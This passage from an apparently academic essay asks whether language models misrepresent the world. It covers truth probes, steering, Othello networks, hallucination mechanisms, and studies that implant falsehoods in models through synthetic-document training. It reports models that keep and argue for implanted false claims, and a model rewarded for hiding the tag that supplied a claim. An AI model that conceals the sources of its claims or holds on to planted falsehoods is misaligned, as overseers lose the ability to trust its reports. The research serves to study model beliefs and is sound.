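Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four conditions more directly. They report strong accuracy in large models, moderate coherence, and consistent directions across subjects when they trained probes on diverse data. Changing activations along these directions also reliably changed what the models did, which bears on the fourth condition, use. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state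 play roughly the role of a belief. But a state that represents what experts say could also meet the first three conditions on most subjects, so meeting them doesn't settle whether the state represents truth or expert opinion.

Recall and popular opinion are easiest to rule out when nobody has written down the answer. In another test, Villuri and colleagues described an ant moving on a grid and proposed a final position. Each false position was the correct endpoint of a different route, so the model couldn't recognise it as false without following the moves. A probe given activations for the final position alone scored 0.50. With the route included, the probe scored 0.70 for two or three moves, while the margin between "YES" and "NO" scored 0.59. For four to six moves, the probe scored only 0.58. So on the short routes, the small model was computing, imperfectly, something about the ant that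 it couldn't have got from any author's opinion.

The results on the logic problems were harder to interpret. The probe still scored 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises, so many of the invalid conclusions looked implausible by themselves. But when an invalid conclusion kept the same words and swapped the roles of the things it mentioned, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the model had to use the premises to get these right.

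These tests show that a model can track whether a conclusion follows or where an ant has ended up. Only a further experiment could show that the same direction also marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true. If a probe trained on ants and invented logic problems worked on misconceptions without further training, it would be much harder to explain as a probe for expert opinion.

Probes may also track visible features of an answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a classifier given only ten features of the text, such as length and formatting, predicted correctness as well as the probes did. With more careful labels, it did better than the probes, scoring 0.95 to the probe's 0.82 on a 4-billion-parameter model. The models often went wrong by writing sentence fragments, which are recognizable from the text alone.

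*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) raises another possibility, that a probe tracks whether a model will keep its answer. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions, then applied it unchanged as a user continued the conversation. The model answered 80 different questions wrongly both at first and when the user asked again. The probe's score rose on 79 of them. It also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell when the model switched from right to wrong.

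A measure of truth shouldn't rise when a model repeats a mistake. But a rise doesn't mean the probe classified the mistake as true, since the score could have risen and still been low. The model's first answer was also part of its input when it repeated the mistake, which may have changed the activations for unrelated reasons. Tran found supporting evidence in Llama-3-8B, but the pattern did not replicate on new questions in four other models. So some probes may measure how settled an answer is, which would make them a poor guide to whether a model that consistently says "the earth is flat" is making an error.

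### When a probe and an answer disagree

Suppose a model outputs "the earth is flat" and a probe on its activations classifies the sentence as false. This disagreement is evidence that the model does not misrepresent the shape of the earth, if the probe detects what the model represents as true. But the probe might instead track what most people say, in which case the result shows only that the model represents the flat-earth claim as a minority view.

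If a model misrepresented the earth, its activations would mark "the earth is flat" as true. When the activation measure scores 0.93 on misconceptions, it rates the false answer higher in about 7% of pairs. In some of these pairs the model may have the facts wrong, and in others the measure may have picked up something other than truth, but the usual scoring counts both as failures of the probe.

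Choosing a probe for its accuracy raises a similar problem. The more closely its readings match the facts, the fewer errors researchers can attribute to the model, just as the horse detector had no errors when its content was taken to be whatever it correlated with best. A probe that scored 1 on every subject would leave no errors, even if the model kept answering "Sydney". Researchers who want to find a model's errors therefore can't keep adjusting the probe until it agrees with the facts.

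Researchers could instead choose the direction using simple cases, such as the ant's position and familiar facts with and without "not", and then apply it unchanged to a claim the model may be wrong about. If the probe marked "the earth is flat" as true in many different settings, and the model's calculations of sunrise times and distances were also based on a flat earth, an error in the model would be more likely than a fault in the probe. We would still need to change the activations to find out whether those calculations use the state that the probe reads. Whether that state is about the earth or about what experts say would also depend partly on why training produced it, which a probe can't show.

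## Interventions on activations and models taught a falsehood

Probing a model's activations can show what information they carry, but not whether the model uses it. An intervention tests this by changing the activations and checking what else changes. Similarly, a wall thermometer and a thermostat's sensor can give the same reading all year, but only warming the sensor switches off the heating. Use matters for misrepresentation because, on Millikan's and Williams's theories, a state represents something only if later processes use it, and a state that represents nothing can't be wrong.

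### A board that exists only in the moves

The best-known early interventions, from 2022 onwards, used small networks trained only on records of the board game Othello. One player places black discs and the other white, taking turns on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The records list only the squares played, such as "d3", not the colours of the discs.

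An Othello game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on e4 and d5, so Black can play d3, c4, f5 or e6. Suppose we change the network's activations so that its representation of d4 switches from white to black. If the network uses this representation, it should stop predicting d3 and c4, which no longer trap anything, and start predicting f6, which now traps the white disc on e5. It can't have learned this from an example, because no game reaches a position with only three black discs and one white disc.

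The actual experiments used later positions, and the networks mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that board. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their tentative argument about board games on such results.

The interventions also produced errors of the kind Petersen was looking for. In the example, d4 is white after the moves so far, but the network's state represents it as black, so the network predicts an illegal move. We can say that an inaccurate state caused this bad prediction without interpreting the output. The experimenters caused this error, but a network could make the same one without intervention if its state became wrong about a disc during a long game.

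It is less clear that the state is about anything outside the text. The moves determine the position, so the network would learn just as well from records a computer generated at random, without any discs existing. A flat-earth post is different, because the earth has a shape whatever the post says. The Othello result shows that prediction alone can produce states about something the text never mentions, but not that it can produce states about the earth rather than about what people write.

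### How an assistant comes to invent an answer

An assistant that admits ignorance might be detecting a gap in its knowledge or imitating modest people. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal state that detects such gaps in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

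They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into a sum of a few directions from a long list. One direction was active almost only for known items, across all four kinds, and another almost only for unknown ones. The second responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the smallest chat model, it declined to answer almost every time. When they changed its weights so that no part of the network could write along that direction, it declined much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they added the "known" direction. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. The researchers had found these directions in the base model,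 so fine-tuning seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

Researchers at Anthropic later traced more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they used the model as a plain text predictor, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. When they asked it in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it had no record of him. They explain the difference in four steps:

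1. The format of a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the assistant declines by default. (A feature is a direction to which researchers have given a meaning.)
2. A name like Michael Batkin leaves this default in place, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it.
3. A name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Other features then supply "basketball".
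4. Sometimes a familiar name suppresses the refusal even though the model has no answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write.

The interventions mostly supported this account. Turning up the "known answer" features made the model choose a seemingly random sport for Batkin, and turning them down eventually made it decline to answer in the Karpathy case. But turning up the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan. Many of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

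### A mistake about what the model knows

Nothing in the Karpathy experiment suggests that the model represented him as an author of the paper. Once it had started to answer, it named a well-known paper from the right field. The error may have come earlier, when the "known answer" features activated. A quiz contestant makes a similar mistake if she recognizes a novelist's name and presses the buzzer, wrongly believing she can remember one of the titles.

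Whether the model was wrong in this way depends on what the "known answer" state represents, and Millikan and Neander would probably disagree about that. On Millikan's theory, the state's consumer is the mechanism that holds back the apology. In training, holding it back presumably helped when the model could give a good answer, so the state means something like "I can answer this", which was false in Karpathy's case. On Neander's theory, if the state responds to well-known names, it represents only that the name is well known. Karpathy's name was well known, so the state was accurate, and the model went wrong by relying on a poor guide to what it could answer.

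The experiments on Gemma can't show whether the state tracks familiarity with a name or something closer to the ability to answer, because the researchers sorted the items by how well the model could answer questions about them. To separate the two, researchers could ask the model about obscure details of famous people's lives and about the single thing an obscure person is known for. The state would follow only the name if it tracked familiarity, but would also follow the question if it tracked something closer to the ability to answer.

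A mistake of this kind at least partly avoids Cojocariu's objection that a model's states have only borrowed contact with the world. Nothing in a model changes when a fire goes out, but teaching it about Michael Batkin through further training would presumably change its response to his name. That training still depends on people, because they decide which answers count as good.

The mechanism also suggests that the refusal should stay in place when a botanist's name was absent from the training data. The assistant is more likely to invent a birthday if the name appeared there often, in the Latin names of plants, but never with a date of birth.

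### Reading a state and changing it

Pushing activations along the direction that a truth probe reads may not be a reliable test of Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition for belief, because the best direction for reading a property may not be the best for changing it. If you weigh a cat by holding it on the bathroom scales and subtracting your own weight, you need your weight to work out the cat's, but changing your weight doesn't change the cat's. A probe may likewise rely on activations that help it read a property but don't affect that property.

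Pushing activations along a truth probe's direction can also change parts of them unrelated to truth. Suppose one number is high for true statements but also contains some noise, while a second number contains only that noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction then raises the first number, which is useful, but also lowers the second. Pushing them along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements changes only the first number.

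Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a whole range of directions between these two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without the property, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects for that variation, as the probe in the example does. When $\lambda$ is very large, the direction is the difference between the averages. A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

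The researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the direction that worked best for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the direction that worked best as a probe. But the exact best direction for steering varied with the layer, the texts and how they applied the push.

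The model may still use the state that a probe detects even if pushing along the probe's direction has little effect. A mismatch between the probing and steering directions also doesn't show that the probe was detecting something other than truth, since both directions in the example come from the same difference between true and false statements. But it does mean that we can't identify a state with whichever direction gives the most accurate probe. Successful steering doesn't settle what the state is about either. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, so a push that favours the true answers might be moving the model towards what experts say.

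Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. They sampled each model's answer several times and sorted the errors by whether the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering made models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where their answers varied, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they repeated the same wrong one. This is what we would expect if the first group were guesses and the second settled mistakes. But a close decision is also easier to change than a lopsided one, whatever makes the model favour an answer.

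### Three ways to implant a falsehood

Interventions on activations usually last for one answer. To give a model a lasting falsehood, researchers have to change its weights, though they can also imitate the effect by stating the falsehood in every prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 prompts designed to convince the model of each falsehood, and the researchers used the most effective one.
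- **Editing.** A program called AlphaEdit located the layer that stored a fact and overwrote the link between its subject and its attribute, for example changing the temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F.
- **Document training.** The model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents, each about 500 tokens long, that treated the falsehood as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

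They used 24 false claims, each with several paragraphs of supporting detail. They called nine egregious, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. Five were subtler, and the other ten concerned events from before or after the model's training cutoff. A flat earth wasn't among the 24, but the false law of gravity is similar because it also contradicts basic science.

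The first tests checked whether the falsehood affected anything besides direct answers. A model that had learned the wrong baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Falsehoods taught by prompting or document training both affected tasks like these, though less so for egregious claims. Models trained on the false law of gravity even changed their estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Editing mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest.

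When the researchers trained a model on paraphrases of a single text instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but worse on the indirect ones. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim without learning to use it.

The researchers next tested whether models would give up the falsehood when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the falsehood for four turns. Prompted models often gave it up, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Letting a document-trained model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference, and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

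Egregious claims were again the exception. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It must have kept some access to the correct law, or at least to the fact that people reject the false one.

### Falsehoods that look true inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 statements about unrelated subjects and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe usually classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false, whether the falsehood was implanted by prompting or by training on documents. The exceptions were the most egregious claims.

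A probe classifying a falsehood as true proves little by itself. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, and many prompted models dropped the falsehood under pressure, yet the probe classified it as true. Perhaps the probe detects what the present text supports, which would also explain why probes struggle with pretence. The result for document training is stronger evidence because the model needs no prompt to produce the false claim.

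The researchers then ran a stricter test on one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanting 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing, for 60 subjects in all. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on 59 subjects at a time and tested them on the one left out. Because some of the implanted claims were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents.

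The table summarises the results for document training.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Does it usually survive pressure? | Ordinary probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Yes | Classifies it as true | Misses all of them |
| Event before the training data ended | Kansas voters approved an amendment that they had in fact rejected | Yes | Classifies it as true | Misses three of five |
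| Subtle technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Classifies it as true | Catches it |
| Egregious claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Catches the most extreme | Catches it |

Training had no existing knowledge to overwrite for the events after the cutoff, and the original model often treated the false versions as plausible. It is therefore not very surprising that they became indistinguishable from facts. The result is more impressive for the three earlier events, because the original training data contradicted the false versions.

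The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a falsehood that the stricter probe flags. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into features and found some for conspiracy theories and false statements, and others for hypothetical situations and for things being normal. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did. The probe could have used that difference, but surprise doesn't imply disbelief. Most people are surprised to learn that Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the sun, but they accept it.

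Training a model on a falsehood also has effects that a mistaken belief wouldn't have on a person. In a small model, Slocum and colleagues compared average activations on ordinary web text before and after the training. The difference pointed to words connected with the implanted claim, even though the text was about other things. A person who is wrong about a baking temperature doesn't think of cakes while reading about football. Adding more of this difference to the activations made the model write text resembling the training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such traces in models trained on five of the same falsehoods, and reports that attempts to reduce them also affected how far the models adopted the falsehood. The traces suggest that a model has partly learned to expect a certain kind of document.

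### Pretending and believing

A model trained on false documents might only have learned to play a character who believes them. Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting a warning at the top of each document that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The warning weakened the model's apparent belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its apparent belief in the others. The original model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still changed its answers.

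In another version, the researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false set of facts was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the falsehood, even though the assistant's answers during training had supported the same claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction directs the changes to a part of the model that handles role play and leaves its ordinary answers unchanged. They haven't located such a part, but the experiment shows that training a model on a falsehood has different results from training it to pretend the falsehood is true.

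Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, each document preceded by its claim in the tag, and then tested it on new claims. If the tag contains the claim that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, the model should account for high altitude when planning a trip to Canada's capital, without mentioning the tag.

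The original model did this 9% of the time on simple questions about new falsehoods, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On some harder tests, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about the one claim, but it changed its answer more readily when a user pushed back.

The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared when the original model processed a false claim from the tag. In the retrained model, they appeared no more often for false claims from the tag than for true claims. A model trained on documents about one falsehood still registered other falsehoods as false. But models trained this way became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the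 model with the tag kept most of that ability.

Sutradhar and Roger trained the model further, rewarding it for not mentioning the tag. They warn that this may have taught it to hide the source of a claim without strengthening its belief in the claim, which makes its behaviour weaker evidence of belief.

The tagged model also makes it harder to infer misrepresentation from internal resemblance. Training selected the mechanism that reads the tag for accepting the tag's content, whatever it is. When the mechanism accepts that New York is the capital of Canada, it does what training favoured, even though the resulting state looks like the model's state for a fact. We could still call the state false based on the mechanisms that use it. The mechanisms that plan trips worked well in earlier training because the locations they received were mostly right, so on Millikan's theory the state may be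 about where Canada's capital is.

### The model trained on a flat earth

Suppose we train an assistant on 40,000 documents that describe the earth as flat. This training favours whatever makes the documents more probable. On a teleosemantic theory, the assistant therefore misrepresents the earth only if the standard for correct representation comes from earlier training.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, whether a false answer counts as misrepresentation depends on whether the documents altered the model's old mechanism for recalling facts or added a new one. The gravity results suggest that a flat-earth model would keep much of the old mechanism, since the gravity model could still identify the false law as false. A more plausible falsehood, such as the result of the Kansas vote, probably replaces the old mechanism. If so, the flat-earth claim is a weaker candidate for misrepresentation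 than the false election result, because the model has more knowledge that conflicts with a flat earth.

Researchers could test this by replacing the trained model's state for the earth with the state it had before the training, both while the model calculates sunrise times and while it answers a direct question about the earth's shape. If both answers went back to a round earth, a single altered state probably caused both flat-earth answers. If the sunrise times had been right all along and only the direct answer changed, the training documents would have added a claim that the rest of the model mostly doesn't use.

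Testing Williams's theory requires a similar experiment on distances, such as the one between Sydney and Santiago, which the usual flat-earth map exaggerates. If training on documents that never mention either city changed the model's internal locations for them, and its answers depended on those locations, the training would have distorted a structure that the model uses. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted falsehoods can affect estimates several logical steps away, but they didn't check whether a structure like this had changed.

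On Fodor's theory, whether the model is mistaken depends on what "flat" means inside it. The model presumably calls the earth flat by applying an internal state that it also applies to tables and floors. If tables stopped activating that state, the earth would probably stop activating it too, but the model could go back to calling the earth round without changing how it treats tables. The state would then mean "flat", and applying it to the earth would be a mistake. A critic could reply that the state depends on talk about tables, not on tables themselves, since the model has never encountered one.

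An interpretationist attributes beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone. On this view, a model that uses the false Kansas result everywhere and defends it under pressure believes it. If a model uses a claim in one task and rejects it in another, as with gravity, there may be no definite answer about whether it believes the claim.

The flat-earth model can be wrong even if prediction is the only standard. If it gives "flat" a probability of 0.9 after "The earth is" in a geography textbook, where 99% of the continuations are "round", its expected loss is 2.28 nats, compared with 0.056 for a model that matches the textbooks. Petersen's remark that the model is doing a good job of predicting text would be true of the synthetic documents but of almost no other text. Still, a bad prediction isn't enough to show misrepresentation, as with the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK".

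If fine-tuned states are about human beliefs, the documents would have taught the model that people think the earth is flat. To test this, we could train one model on documents in which the earth is flat but most people wrongly think it is round, and another on documents in which the earth is round but most people wrongly think it is flat. If the first model calculated with a flat earth and the second with a round one, the state they used would not be about majority opinion. It might still be about what the documents' authors believe, and no set of documents can fully rule that out, because every document has an apparent author.

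Mácha's position is easier to test. If models only had associations between tokens, overwriting the link between a subject and an attribute should work about as well as training on documents. But overwriting rarely affected related tasks, while training on documents affected distantly related estimates and carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. That is much closer to how a proposition would behave. Cojocariu could still accept all these results and say that the documents, like the raters' judgments, are only other people's words.

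The most useful comparison here is with the 20 implanted truths, which went into the model by the same method as the 20 falsehoods. For the most plausible claims, the stricter probe found no difference inside the model between the truths and the falsehoods. If the truths represent the world, it is hard to deny that the falsehoods misrepresent it. Someone who thinks the falsehoods only match their documents has to say the same about the truths, and perhaps about everything else the model learned from text.
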